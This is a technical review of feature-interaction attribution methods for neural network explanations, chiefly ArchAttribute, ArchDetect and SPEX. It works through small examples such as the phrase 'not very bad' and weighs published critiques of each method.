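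The underlying bias also persists in commercial systems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of content-moderation services, found that "gay", "Jews" and "disabled" were among the words that contributed most when the services mistook harmless text for hate speech.

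## ArchAttribute: scoring a group on its own against the baseline

ArchAttribute scores a group of features by keeping that group and setting all other features to the baseline. It uses only this baseline context, whereas SOC averages over many sampled contexts. ArchAttribute is half of Archipelago, a method by Tsang and colleagues. The other half, ArchDetect, finds interacting features and splits the input into non-overlapping groups. ArchAttribute can also score groups found in other ways.

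### The formula

For a group I, the score is

score(I) = v(I) − v(none)

In "not very bad", v(none) is 0, so "very bad" scores −6 and "not … bad" scores 2. Each score is the sum of the interaction dividends of the group and its smaller nonempty subsets. For "not … bad", these are 0 for "not", −4 for "bad" and 6 for the pair, which add up to 2. Because the sum includes the main effect of "bad", the score is a group contribution, not an interaction surplus.

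ArchAttribute needs only two runs of the model however large the group is, while the number of runs needed for a surplus grows quickly with group size. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give that number as 2ˢ for s features, which is 1,024 for ten image regions.

The formula contains no target values from outside the group, so the score satisfies context independence exactly. Replacing "not" with "really" leaves the score of "very bad" at −6. This holds for sentences of the same length with the phrase in the same position. Masking replaces a word with a padding token, so a longer sentence puts more padding around the phrase, which may change the network's output.

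Tsang and colleagues call this isolation an "island effect". In their account, "not" interacts with "very bad" because small changes to "not" can change the prediction a lot. As "not" moves towards the blank token in word-embedding space, small changes stop mattering. They conclude that the blank does not specifically interact with "very bad", so the score shows the phrase by itself.

This intuition about how networks treat blanks can be wrong. One NeurIPS reviewer of Tsang and colleagues' paper doubted that a baseline with no interactions exists. Another reason for caution is the LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained with reversed labels for single words. Scores based on isolated words would have misdescribed how it treated sentences.

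### Completeness

ArchAttribute's scores sum to the target output minus the baseline output if the groups cover all the features, do not overlap and do not interact with one another. Under these conditions, the model's output on every masked input is a sum with one function per group, plus a constant b:

f(x) = g₁(features in I₁) + … + gₛ(features in Iₛ) + b

The proof by Tsang and colleagues then takes four steps:

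1. With only group Iₖ kept, the output v(Iₖ) is gₖ at its target values, plus every other g at its baseline values, plus b.
2. The output v(none) is every g at its baseline values, plus b.
3. Subtracting cancels b and all the other groups, which leaves score(Iₖ) = gₖ(target) − gₖ(baseline).
4. Adding up the scores of all the groups gives f(target) − f(baseline).

Step 3 depends on the groups not interacting. In "not very bad", all three words interact, so the only valid grouping is the whole phrase, which gives a complete but uninformative score of 1. Splitting the phrase into "not" and "very bad" gives 0 − 6 = −6, which is 7 too low. The missing 7 is the sum of the dividends that span both groups: 6 for "not … bad" and 1 for all three words.

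Group scores can add up to nearly the right total even when the groups interact. Splitting the phrase into "very" and "not … bad" gives 0 + 2 = 2, which is only 1 too high because the crossing dividends of −2 and 1 partly cancel.

Tsang and colleagues list completeness as an advantage of ArchAttribute over SOC, contextual decomposition and the Shapley interaction index, and acknowledge that Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians have it too. Unlike those last two methods, ArchAttribute needs the features to be divided into separate groups, and such a grouping rarely fits a real network exactly.

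ArchAttribute also satisfies group versions of the usual axioms for feature attribution, including sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry. Sensitivity means that a group gets a nonzero score if the target and baseline differ only in that group and their outputs differ, and a score of zero if the model ignores the group. Implementation invariance means that the scores are the same for two networks that compute the same function.

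These follow almost immediately from the formula, which is just a difference between two outputs, so they do little to show that this is the right difference to report.

### Set Attribution

Tsang and colleagues add their own axiom, Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of non-overlapping groups of features, and each function equals zero for some input, then each group's score must equal the value of its function. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the first two features together must get x₁x₂, and the third must get x₃.

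As written, the axiom can require two different scores for the same group. The same model can also be written as (x₁x₂ − 5) + (x₃ + 5), and both functions have roots here too. When Tsang and colleagues prove that ArchAttribute satisfies the axiom, they add the condition that each function is zero at the baseline. This removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the required score identical to gₖ(target) − gₖ(baseline), which is ArchAttribute's score from step 3 of the completeness proof.

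To show that other methods violate Set Attribution, Tsang and colleagues use

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1

They say the axiom assigns ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) to the group of x₁ and x₃, and ReLU(x₂) + 1 to x₂. If every feature is 1, the scores are 3 and 2.

The axiom does not apply to this example, because the final constant leaves ReLU(x₂) + 1 without a root. ArchAttribute doesn't produce the required scores either. With a baseline of −1 for every feature, it gives the group 3 and x₂ only 1, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Contextual decomposition gives 3.75 and 1.25, since it divides the constant in proportion to the two parts. Without the constant, both methods give 3 and 1, as the axiom requires.

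In this example, ArchAttribute still differs from methods based on the surplus. For x₁ and x₃, the surplus is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, and each feature also has a main effect of 1. Shapley-Taylor of order 2 gives these three numbers separately, while ArchAttribute gives their sum. Tsang and colleagues prove that no choice of baseline could make the surplus equal ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) for every target, because the surplus is zero whenever x₃ is at its baseline value, however large x₁ is.

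Set Attribution is a neutral requirement for an explanation with exactly one number per group, because if a group adds the same amount whatever the other groups do, that amount is the obvious score. But an explanation that also has separate terms for x₁ and x₃ can satisfy the axiom only by moving their main effects into the pair's term. In that case, the axiom builds in the quantity that Tsang and colleagues prefer, so violating it is not evidence against a surplus-based method.

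A NeurIPS reviewer of Tsang and colleagues' paper asked for examples in which violating the axioms gives a wrong idea of the model. After reading their reply, the reviewer still thought that neither this paper nor related work had tested what goes wrong when a method violates the axioms, and called this a problem for the whole field.

### The dispute over "bad" and "awful"

The main disagreement about ArchAttribute concerns words with similar meanings. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 for the baseline, −4 for "bad", −4 for "awful" and −5 for both together. The surplus is −5 + 4 + 4 + 0 = +3, while the group contribution is −5.

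Tsang and colleagues argue that a positive score for two negative adjectives is uninterpretable. Their example is "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", a sentence that Janizek and colleagues had used to demonstrate Integrated Hessians. Integrated Hessians and Shapley-Taylor both gave positive scores to pairs of these adjectives, while ArchAttribute gave negative ones. Tsang and colleagues accept the surplus as a way to detect interactions but object to using it as an attribution, because how strongly features interact differs from what they contribute to the prediction.

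Tsang and colleagues judge explanations by "coherence", or agreement with what people already believe. Otherwise, they say, users may think a working model has failed. This standard measures plausibility, not faithfulness. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers did not see why subtracting the baseline output should make a score easier to interpret. Another found no evidence that it did and suggested a study with people.

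Janizek and colleagues reply that the positive score is correct because it shows saturation. One negative adjective is enough to make a phrase negative, and each further one adds less. They tested this on DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained to classify film reviews. Its confidence that the review was negative was

- 0.9981 for "a bad movie"
- 0.9983 after adding "terrible"
- 0.9984 after adding "awful"
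- 0.9984 after adding "horrible".

Using probabilities instead of log-odds can create a surplus by itself, but that does not explain the whole pattern, because the model also seems to saturate. In log-odds, which have no upper limit, the four values are about 6.26, 6.38, 6.44 and 6.44, so the three extra adjectives together added less than 0.2.

Both scores are correct, and neither is enough by itself. The table shows three hypothetical models that ArchAttribute can't tell apart:

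| Output for "bad" | Output for "awful" | Output for both | Group contribution | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | +3 |
| −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In the top row the words overlap, in the middle row they do not interact, and in the bottom row they matter only in combination. Archipelago's detector would separate the middle row from the others, but it could not tell overlap from reinforcement because squaring the surplus removes its sign.

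The surplus is just as ambiguous without the main effects. "Bad" and "awful" have a surplus of +3 because they overlap, while "not" and "bad" have a surplus of +6 because "not" reverses "bad". Tsang and colleagues are therefore right that a chart showing only +3 would mislead many readers. Showing the −4 for each word next to the +3 would fix this, and the three numbers would sum to −5.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, offer another way to describe the same outputs. They call the dividend an AND interaction, since it takes effect only when every feature in the group is present. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one is present. Their example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make it negative. For a group S, the OR interaction is

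OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(all features except L)

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S. If "bad" and "awful" are the only two words, the pair gets −(−5 + 4 + 4 + 0) = −3, and each word gets −5 + 4 = −1. Either word triggers the shared −3 and adds its own −1, so one word gives −4 and both give −5.

This description still shows the saturation and gives the pair a negative score. The absolute values of its OR interactions sum to 5, compared with 11 for the dividends −4, −4 and +3. Li and Zhang look for the mixture of AND and OR interactions that makes this sum smallest. The model's behaviour is the same under each description, so the sign of a pair's score depends partly on which description is chosen.

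### Is ArchAttribute a Group Shapley value?

Janizek and colleagues also argue that ArchAttribute is not an interaction score. They call the comparison with Integrated Hessians "faulty" because ArchAttribute measures a group's total contribution, while Integrated Hessians measures non-additivity. Tsang and colleagues had compared the methods partly by how well their scores matched human sentiment labels for phrases. A measure of non-additivity leaves out main effects, so there is little reason to expect it to match such labels.

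Janizek and colleagues prove that ArchAttribute equals a Group Shapley value, which is the Shapley value with whole groups of features as the players. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) defines the worth of a set of groups as the model's output when all their features are present. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) traces the idea to Gul (1989) and shows that, for a fixed grouping, only the Group Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness and the dummy axiom.

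The proof by Janizek and colleagues is short. If group I does not interact with any outside feature, adding I changes the output by the same amount in every context:

v(I) − v(none) = v(S and I) − v(S) for every set S of outside features

The left side is ArchAttribute's score. The Group Shapley value is a weighted average of the right side over different sets S, with weights that sum to 1. The right side has the same value for every S, so the two scores are equal.

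The algebra is correct, but the condition makes every such average equal, whatever its weights, so the theorem doesn't link ArchAttribute to the Shapley weights in particular. When the condition fails, ArchAttribute is only one of the terms in the average. With "not" and "very bad" as the two players, "very bad" changes the output by −6 if it comes first and by +1 if it comes second. Its Group Shapley value is therefore −2.5, while its ArchAttribute score is −6. "Not" has a Group Shapley value of 3.5 and an ArchAttribute score of 0. The Group Shapley values sum to 1, as they should, and the ArchAttribute scores sum to −6.

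The broader conclusion of Janizek and colleagues doesn't need the theorem. In the middle row of the table above, "bad" and "awful" do not interact, yet ArchAttribute gives the pair −5, whereas an interaction score would be zero. Fumagalli and colleagues classify ArchAttribute in the same way without assuming separate groups. They call it a "pure joint effect" and reserve "interaction effect" for quantities based on the surplus. *GRANITE* (2026) keeps this distinction. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, likewise contrast a group's average contribution with the existing interaction indices.

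A later survey by Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, also makes the name "interaction attribution" seem too broad for ArchAttribute. It defines an interaction as any non-additive effect and divides the field into finding groups that interact and understanding how a given group interacts. A score of −5 for "bad" and "awful" gives the effect of the group but not how the two words interact.

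### Removing the group instead of keeping it

The complementary score starts from the full input and removes the group:

complementary score(I) = v(all) − v(all except I)

This is occlusion applied to a group. Tsang and colleagues call it Difference in their experiments and show that it satisfies completeness under the same assumption as ArchAttribute. The proof changes only in steps 1 and 2, where the other groups have their target values instead of their baseline values. The terms for those groups still cancel, so the score is again gₖ(target) − gₖ(baseline).

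If the groups do not interact, the two scores are therefore identical, so an axiom that covers only this case, such as Set Attribution, cannot distinguish between them. The complementary score also satisfies the sensitivity, invariance, linearity and symmetry axioms, so choosing ArchAttribute requires another reason, such as its context independence.

When groups do interact, the scores can have opposite signs. Removing "very bad" from "not very bad" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its complementary score is +1, compared with −6 from ArchAttribute. The next table adds the surplus for comparison:

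| Pair | Quantity | Third word masked | Third word kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, bad | Group contribution | −6 | 1 |
| very, bad | Surplus | −2 | −1 |
| not, bad | Group contribution | 2 | 1 |
| not, bad | Surplus | 6 | 7 |

The group contributions in the "masked" column are ArchAttribute scores, and those in the "kept" column are complementary scores. ArchAttribute sums the dividends of the sets that lie entirely inside the group, and the complementary score also includes sets that are only partly inside it. For "very bad", the complementary score adds the 6 for "not … bad" and the 1 for all three words to the ArchAttribute score of −6, which gives +1.

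Swapping the target and the baseline turns ArchAttribute into the complementary score with its sign reversed. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same swap to show that an OR interaction is a kind of AND interaction.

Saturation affects the two scores in opposite ways. Suppose the output is −4 with one of the adjectives "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible", and −5 with two or more. If a user splits the four words into two pairs, ArchAttribute gives each pair −5, for a total of −10 instead of the correct −5. The complementary score gives each pair 0, because the other pair is enough to keep the output at −5. With exactly two groups, the errors in the two totals are always equal and opposite, and the average of a group's two scores is its Group Shapley value, here −2.5 for each pair.

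Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a real language model trained on film reviews. The model rated "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" as positive. Keeping only the word "but" lowered the output relative to the baseline, so ArchAttribute would give the word a negative score. In the full sentence, however, "but" had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", and removing it would make the predicted sentiment less positive.

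## ArchDetect: finding which features interact

ArchAttribute can score any group of features, but the user has to choose the groups, and a 20-word sentence has about a million possible groups. ArchDetect chooses groups by measuring how strongly each pair of features interacts and joining the strongest pairs into larger groups.

### Two earlier detectors

Michael Tsang, the first author of the Archipelago paper, had already led the work on two other detectors. Neural Interaction Detection, from 2017, finds interactions in the weights of a trained feedforward network. Features can interact only if their signals meet in some hidden unit before the output, and the method searches the first hidden layer for such units. The strength of a pair is

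strength(i, j) = Σ (strength of the unit's paths to the output) × min(|wᵢ|, |wⱼ|)

The sum runs over the hidden units, and wᵢ is the weight from feature i to the unit. Suppose a unit has weights of 3, 2 and 0.1 for three features, and its paths to the output have a combined strength of 0.5. The unit adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the strength of the first two features as a pair, but 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to any pair that includes the third.

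For larger groups, the method assumes that each hidden unit captures at most one interaction. The only groups it considers for a unit are the two features with the largest weights into it, the top three, and so on. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Can I trust you more?* that this takes only one trained network, whereas testing every possible group among p features by training separate models would take about 2ᵖ models. Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, found that the method recovered larger interactions nearly as well as Additive Groves, the leading method at the time, and ran orders of magnitude faster.

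Neural Interaction Detection gives one ranking for the whole network, so it cannot explain a particular prediction. Relying on the weights can also be misleading. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10) have the same weights, but if both features stay between −1 and 1, the input to the second ReLU is always positive, so the features do not interact in that function. The method is also restricted to plain feedforward networks. Janizek and colleagues note that it does not work with convolutions, recurrent units or self-attention, which most networks for text and images use.

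MAHE (Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Explanations), the method in *Can I trust you more?*, avoids both restrictions by imitating the model near one input. For a sentence, it switches off random sets of words and records the model's output each time. It then trains a small feedforward network to predict these outputs from the list of words left on, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. Neural Interaction Detection can then detect interactions from the weights of this surrogate network, whatever the original model's architecture.

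To score the interactions, MAHE fits a linear model to the same samples and adds a small network for each of the top-ranked groups. It stops adding groups when the error on held-out samples no longer falls by more than 10%. When MAHE imitated a sentiment LSTM using 5,000 samples per sentence, adding one group cut the average squared error from 0.101 to 0.056, and adding the full set cut it to 0.024. The LSTM was therefore far from additive near these inputs.

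Tsang and colleagues also used MAHE on a model that translates English into French. French uses "cet" for "this" or "that" before a masculine noun that starts with a vowel sound, so the choice depends on two English words. MAHE detected an interaction between "this" and "event" in 38 sentences, and the interaction favoured "cet" in all of them. The researchers then retrained the model to reverse the interaction in a single sentence. After that, the interaction counted against "cet" in all 39 sentences where MAHE found it. This is good evidence that the model used the interaction generally, rather than it being an artefact of the surrogate.

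MAHE's main weakness is that it explains the surrogate, which depends on how far the samples are from the original input. If they are too far away, the groups can become too large to be informative, and Tsang and colleagues recommend tuning the distance for each task. The surrogate can also overfit when there are many features, and MAHE has to train several networks for every prediction it explains.

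The scores are also not unique when groups share a feature. Suppose the explanation contains g₁(x₁, x₂) + g₂(x₂, x₃). Adding a function of x₂ to g₁ and subtracting it from g₂ changes both scores but not their total, so the data cannot determine how much each group contributed. In the Archipelago paper, Tsang and colleagues criticise MAHE for this and avoid the problem by using groups that do not overlap.

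### Two contexts for every pair

ArchDetect needs no surrogate because it computes interaction surpluses directly from the model's outputs on masked inputs. Ideally, one would average a pair's squared surplus over every possible context. Squaring keeps positive and negative surpluses from canceling, so the average is zero only if the surplus is zero in every context.

For example, in a majority vote with three voters, a pair's surpluses of +1 and −1 cancel in the Shapley interaction index, but their squares average 1.

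But the number of contexts doubles with each additional feature, so ArchDetect uses only two of them:

strength(i, j) = ½ × [ surplus(i, j | none)² + surplus(i, j | all others)² ]

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Set all other features to the baseline and compute the surplus of each pair.
2. Set all other features to their target values and compute the surplus of each pair again.
3. Square the two surpluses of each pair and average them.
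4. Rank the pairs by this average and keep the top k.
5. Merge kept pairs that share a feature until no groups overlap. Each remaining feature forms a group by itself.

ArchAttribute then scores every group. (The general formula also divides each surplus by the distances between the target and baseline values, but Tsang and colleagues set these distances to 1 for text and images.)

The two contexts reveal different kinds of interaction. Tsang and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that detects a cat only when the ear, nose and fur are all present. In the baseline context, the fur is missing, so adding the ear and nose changes nothing and their surplus is 0. In the target context, the fur is present and the output is 1 with both the ear and the nose and 0 otherwise, so the surplus is 1 and the interaction is detected.

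Detecting an interaction between redundant words requires the baseline context. In the earlier example, the output is −4 with one of the adjectives "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible", and −5 with two or more. If "terrible" and "horrible" stay in the input, removing "bad", "awful" or both leaves the output at −5, so the surplus is 0. If padding replaces "terrible" and "horrible", the surplus is 3, as before.

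Another reason Tsang and colleagues give for the baseline context is that ArchAttribute uses it too. They compared explanations with and without it and judged that including it led to groups with more salient words and image patches. They compared them by looking at examples, so the result is evidence of plausibility.

ArchDetect resembles a Shapley interaction index that uses only the smallest and largest contexts and squares the surpluses. With three features, these are the only contexts and the index weights them equally, so the two methods differ only in the squaring. For a 20-word sentence, the two contexts carry about 11% of the index's weight, so ArchDetect approximates the index poorly for long inputs. However, it is used only to rank pairs, not to divide up the prediction.

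### The number of model runs

Each surplus requires four outputs, but different pairs share many of them. In the baseline context, the method needs the output with no features kept, with each single feature kept, and with each pair kept. In the target context, it needs the output with nothing removed, with each single feature removed, and with each pair removed. For p features, the total is

2 × [ 1 + p + p(p − 1)/2 ]

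This comes to 422 runs for a 20-word sentence and 1,642 for 40 features, compared with 6,240 for 40 features if four new outputs were computed per pair and context. With five features, the formula gives 32 runs, which is as many as running every possible masked input, so it reduces the number of runs only when there are at least six features.

The number of runs still grows with the square of the number of features, reaching about a million for 1,000 features. For images, Tsang and colleagues therefore use patches of similar neighbouring pixels as features instead of single pixels. An image with 30 patches takes 932 runs.

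### From pairs to groups

The phrase "not very bad" has only three words, so the two contexts are the only ones there are and the strengths are exact averages:

| Pair | Surplus, third word masked | Surplus, third word kept | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 6 | 7 | 42.5 |
| very, bad | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| not, very | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The ranking is sensible, because "not" acts strongly on "bad" while "very" has a much smaller effect. Squaring exaggerates the difference between the two pairs. Their surpluses differ by a factor of 3 to 7, but the strength of "not" and "bad" is 17 times that of "very" and "bad".

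The explanation depends on how many pairs the user keeps:

| Pairs kept | Groups and their ArchAttribute scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not: 0; very: 0; bad: −4 | −4 |
| 1 | not, bad: 2; very: 0 | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | not, very, bad: 1 | 1 |

The actual change in output is 1. Keeping one pair leaves the sum 1 too high but gives the most useful explanation, because it shows that "not … bad" counts as praise. Keeping a second pair corrects the sum, but it merges all three words into one group, so the explanation only repeats the prediction.

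A larger interaction requires all the pairs of features inside it to interact, so if the detector finds every interacting pair, merging them keeps the larger interaction within one group. Janizek and colleagues say this clustering aims to confine interactions to features in the same group. That requires keeping every interacting pair, however weak the interaction, and in a real network nearly every pair interacts.

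Merging can also join features that don't interact. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" interacts with "movie", all three words end up in one group even if "not" and "movie" don't interact. Similarly, if one word interacts with k others, merging puts all k + 1 words in the same group.

ArchDetect can find groups whose members are far apart, whereas SOC can only score contiguous phrases. In a BERT classifier's prediction for the review "a lousy movie that's not merely unwatchable, but also unlistenable", ArchDetect found an interaction between "lousy" and a distant "un". ArchAttribute gave the group a negative score, which fits the review.

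### Choosing how many pairs to keep

Tsang and colleagues kept the top three pairs for sentences and the top five for images. A fixed number is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the length of the input or the strength of the interactions. In a four-word sentence, three pairs chosen at random would merge all four words into one group 80% of the time. The method would also return three pairs for a sentence even if the model had no interactions.

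One NeurIPS reviewer of Tsang and colleagues' paper called the choice of threshold critical for any explanation shown to users, because realistic models probably have nonzero interaction strengths for all pairs of features. Another asked how large a strength must be to conclude that two features interact. The meta-review listed a discussion of thresholds among the additions to make.

The published version suggests a slider that lets the user change k and watch groups form, but it gives no rule for choosing k. Changing k takes little compute because the pairwise strengths stay the same and only new groups need scores. In one example, BERT classified as positive a review that called a film "predictable" but said it "jumps through the expected hoops with style". With k = 0, "predictable" and "but" had negative scores. As k increased, they joined a group with "jumps" and "style", and the group's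 score was positive.

A slider is useful for exploring a prediction, but the user still has to decide whether "predictable" belongs in the negative column or in a positive group, which are quite different explanations. Anyone who publishes only one explanation should therefore report the value of k, and preferably show the results at nearby values.

Completeness offers a partial check. A user could keep adding pairs until the sum of the group scores is close enough to the actual change in output, which requires at most one extra run per new group. But interactions between groups can still cancel in the sum, and a single group of all the features always meets the criterion, so this check has to be balanced against a preference for small groups.

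### Interactions that appear only in mixed contexts

Because ArchDetect skips all the other contexts, it can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are present and some are absent. Tsang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, in any set of more than three features, a mixture of target and baseline values never causes an interaction among all of them. They reason that a blank token has no meaning, so "bad", "terrible", a blank and "horrible" should not produce an interaction among all four.

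The assumption fails when the absence of a feature matters. Consider

f = x₁x₂(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄)

with a target of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. The output is 1 if features 1 and 2 are present and features 3 and 4 are both absent. A sentiment classifier might behave like this if two words together counted as praise unless either of two other words cancelled it.

For features 1 and 2, the surplus is 1 in the baseline context, where nothing cancels their effect, and 0 in the target context. For features 3 and 4, it is 0 in the baseline context and 1 in the target context, where only removing both gives a nonzero output. Both pairs therefore have a strength of ½.

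ArchDetect gives the other four pairs a strength of 0. Features 1 and 3, for example, have a surplus of −1 when feature 2 is present and feature 4 is absent, but ArchDetect never tests that context. Averaging over all four contexts would give all six pairs the same strength, ¼.

ArchDetect therefore returns the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}. ArchAttribute gives {1, 2} a score of 1 and {3, 4} a score of 0, for a total of 1. The correct total is 0, because the output is 0 at both the target and the baseline. The explanation shows that features 1 and 2 raised the prediction but omits that features 3 and 4 cancelled this increase. In this case, at least, a user could notice the error by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output.

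The method does handle one cancelling feature. For x₁x₂(1 − x₃), all three pairs have a strength of ½, so merging them gives a single group with the correct score of 0. With three features, the context of a pair is a single feature, either present or absent, so the method checks every possible context.

A NeurIPS reviewer proposed a more extreme counterexample, a function that outputs 1 only if exactly five of ten of the features have their target values. ArchDetect tests only inputs in which zero, one, two, eight, nine or ten of them do, so it detects no interaction. The function violates ArchDetect's assumption, and the reviewer was satisfied after the authors clarified that assumption.

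Adding random contexts would help in both cases. If a context sets each of the other features to its target or baseline value with equal probability, it reveals the interaction between features 1 and 3 a quarter of the time. Ten such contexts would all miss it about 6% of the time. In the reviewer's example, a single random context gives any two of the ten features a nonzero surplus 71% of the time. For 40 features, each additional context takes 821 runs, half as many as ArchDetect's original two contexts combined.

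But random contexts cannot replace the original two. If an output requires 20 features together, a pair of them has a nonzero surplus only when the other 18 are all present. A random context meets this condition once in 262,144 tries, while the target context always does. This is also why ArchDetect ranked every interacting pair correctly in synthetic tests that its designers built around such functions.

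### Are two contexts enough in practice?

Tsang and colleagues tested this on BERT, which they had trained on film reviews from SST, and on ResNet152, a convolutional network for images. They calculated pairwise strengths from one context, then two, then three and so on, and each time recorded how much the top five and top ten pairs overlapped with those from the previous step.

One version started with the target and the baseline, then added random contexts. The other used only random contexts. When the baseline was added after the target, the overlap was very low, much lower than between two random contexts. It jumped when a third context was added and soon stabilised. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the results support using two contexts and ignoring interactions that appear only in mixed contexts.

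The low overlap at the second step is convincing evidence that the target and baseline contexts contain different information. Using only one of them would often have produced different groups.

The high overlap at the third step is weaker evidence, because averaging makes a ranking more stable even if the new context contains important interactions. Suppose one pair has an average squared surplus of 10 over the first two contexts and another has an average of 4. The weaker pair can move ahead only if its squared surplus in the third context exceeds the stronger pair's by more than 12. The overlap between successive steps can therefore stay high while the ranking gradually moves away from the initial one.

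A single random context also misses many mixed interactions, as happened with features 1 and 3. Comparing the top pairs from two contexts with the top pairs from all contexts would be more informative. For a 12-word sentence, this takes only 4,096 model runs.

### Applications to chest X-rays and advertising

Tsang and colleagues applied Archipelago to COVID-Net, a 2020 classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They kept the top five pairs of image patches in randomly selected X-rays that the network had classified as positive. The groups with positive scores consistently covered the area of the great vessels, the large blood vessels near the heart. This gives doctors a specific region to examine, but it doesn't establish that the vessels themselves matter. The network could have responded to differences in how hospitals took the images, and the study had no medical labels showing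 which regions should affect the classification.

Tsang and colleagues also explained a prediction by AutoInt, a recommendation model, using data from the advertising company Avazu. The features were columns in a table. Archipelago put the user's device and the banner position in one group, and the hour, the website's domain and an anonymous column in another. The first group had a positive score, from which they infer that the model chooses the banner position based on the user's device.

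That reading goes too far. The model predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement and does not decide where to place banners. The positive score means that this device and this position together raised the prediction relative to the baseline. Because the score is a group contribution, it includes main effects, and a prominent banner position might account for most of it whatever the device. This can be checked using the model's outputs with the device alone and with the position alone, which ArchDetect has already computed.

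## Methods that rely on only a few interactions mattering

ArchDetect saves computation by testing only pairs of features, and only in two contexts. Other methods save it by assuming sparsity, meaning that a few of the 2ⁿ possible interactions account for almost all of the model's output. A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, far too many to score one by one. But if only a hundred of those groups matter, a method may find them with far fewer runs of the model.

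*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to search for interactions in texts of 1,000 words or more. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works with much shorter inputs, of about ten text segments, and has tried to prove that only a few interactions matter in trained networks.

### The Fourier form

Interaction dividends describe v(S) as a sum in which each group of features contributes only when the masked input keeps all its members. SPEX uses a different sum, the Fourier form:

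v(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × F(T)

The sum runs over all groups T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of T's members that the masked input keeps. Every Fourier coefficient F(T) therefore contributes to every output. It counts as positive if the masked input keeps an even number of T's members, and as negative if it keeps an odd number. The coefficients come from a very similar formula, which sums over all sets S:

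F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × v(S)

The table applies both descriptions to "not" and "bad" from the running example, with padding in place of "very".

| Words | v(S) | Interaction dividend | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| not | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| bad | −4 | −4 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |

The coefficient of the pair, for instance, is (0 − 0 + 4 + 2)/4 = 1.5. To convert back, add up the coefficients of a group and of every larger group that contains it, then multiply by a power of −2:

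dividend(S) = (−2)^|S| × Σ F(T)

For "bad", this gives −2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = −4. Multiplying a single feature's coefficient by −2 gives the average effect of adding that feature, with every context weighted equally. For "not", the average is 3, since its effect is 0 without "bad" and 6 with it.

The main reason to prefer the Fourier form is that it is less sensitive to noise. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), from Zhang's group, prove in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that small random errors in the outputs cause errors in the dividends that grow quickly with group size. Each additional feature in a group doubles the variance, so the error in a ten-feature dividend is 32 times as large as the error in one output. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, which shrinks the error. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched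 for dividends directly, failed in practice because of this noise.

A model can be sparse in its dividends but not in its Fourier coefficients, or the reverse. A model that outputs 1 when five particular words are all present and 0 otherwise has one nonzero dividend but 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each 1/32 in size. Conversely, a single Fourier coefficient for five words corresponds to 32 dividends, the largest 32 times the coefficient's size. This matters little if the important groups are small, since a pair in one form becomes only four terms in the other.

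### How SPEX searches

SPEX chooses its masks so that a few important coefficients stand out. It has four steps:

1. Connect each of b switches to a random half of the features, so that flipping a switch masks or restores all the features connected to it. Run the model at every combination of switch positions. With b = 8, this batch has 256 masked inputs.
2. Compute the Fourier form of these 256 outputs as if the switches were the features. This gives 256 totals, and each coefficient of the full model is part of exactly one of them.
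3. Repeat the batch many times, each time with a different set of features reversed throughout. A coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its features, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.
4. Do the same with two new sets of random connections. Subtract each coefficient found so far from the totals that contain it and search again, until nothing new appears.

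Step 2 relies on sparsity. If 100 coefficients matter, about two thirds of them will each be the only important one in their total. If thousands matter, nearly every total contains several, and the signs in step 3 no longer identify any single group.

Suppose a total contains only the coefficient of "not … bad". Reversing "not" throughout the batch changes the total's sign, while reversing "very" does not. Testing each feature separately this way would take one repeat per feature. SPEX instead chooses sets of features to reverse using a BCH code, a type of code developed to correct errors in digital messages. For 1,000 features, 55 repeats are enough.

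The repair is useful because small coefficients in the same total can make some of the signs wrong. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the basic decoder is guaranteed to recover a group if the number of features in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The decoder can therefore tolerate two wrong signs for a group of three features, but it is not guaranteed to recover a group of six. They also use a decoder that gives less weight to doubtful signs, which can recover some groups beyond this limit.

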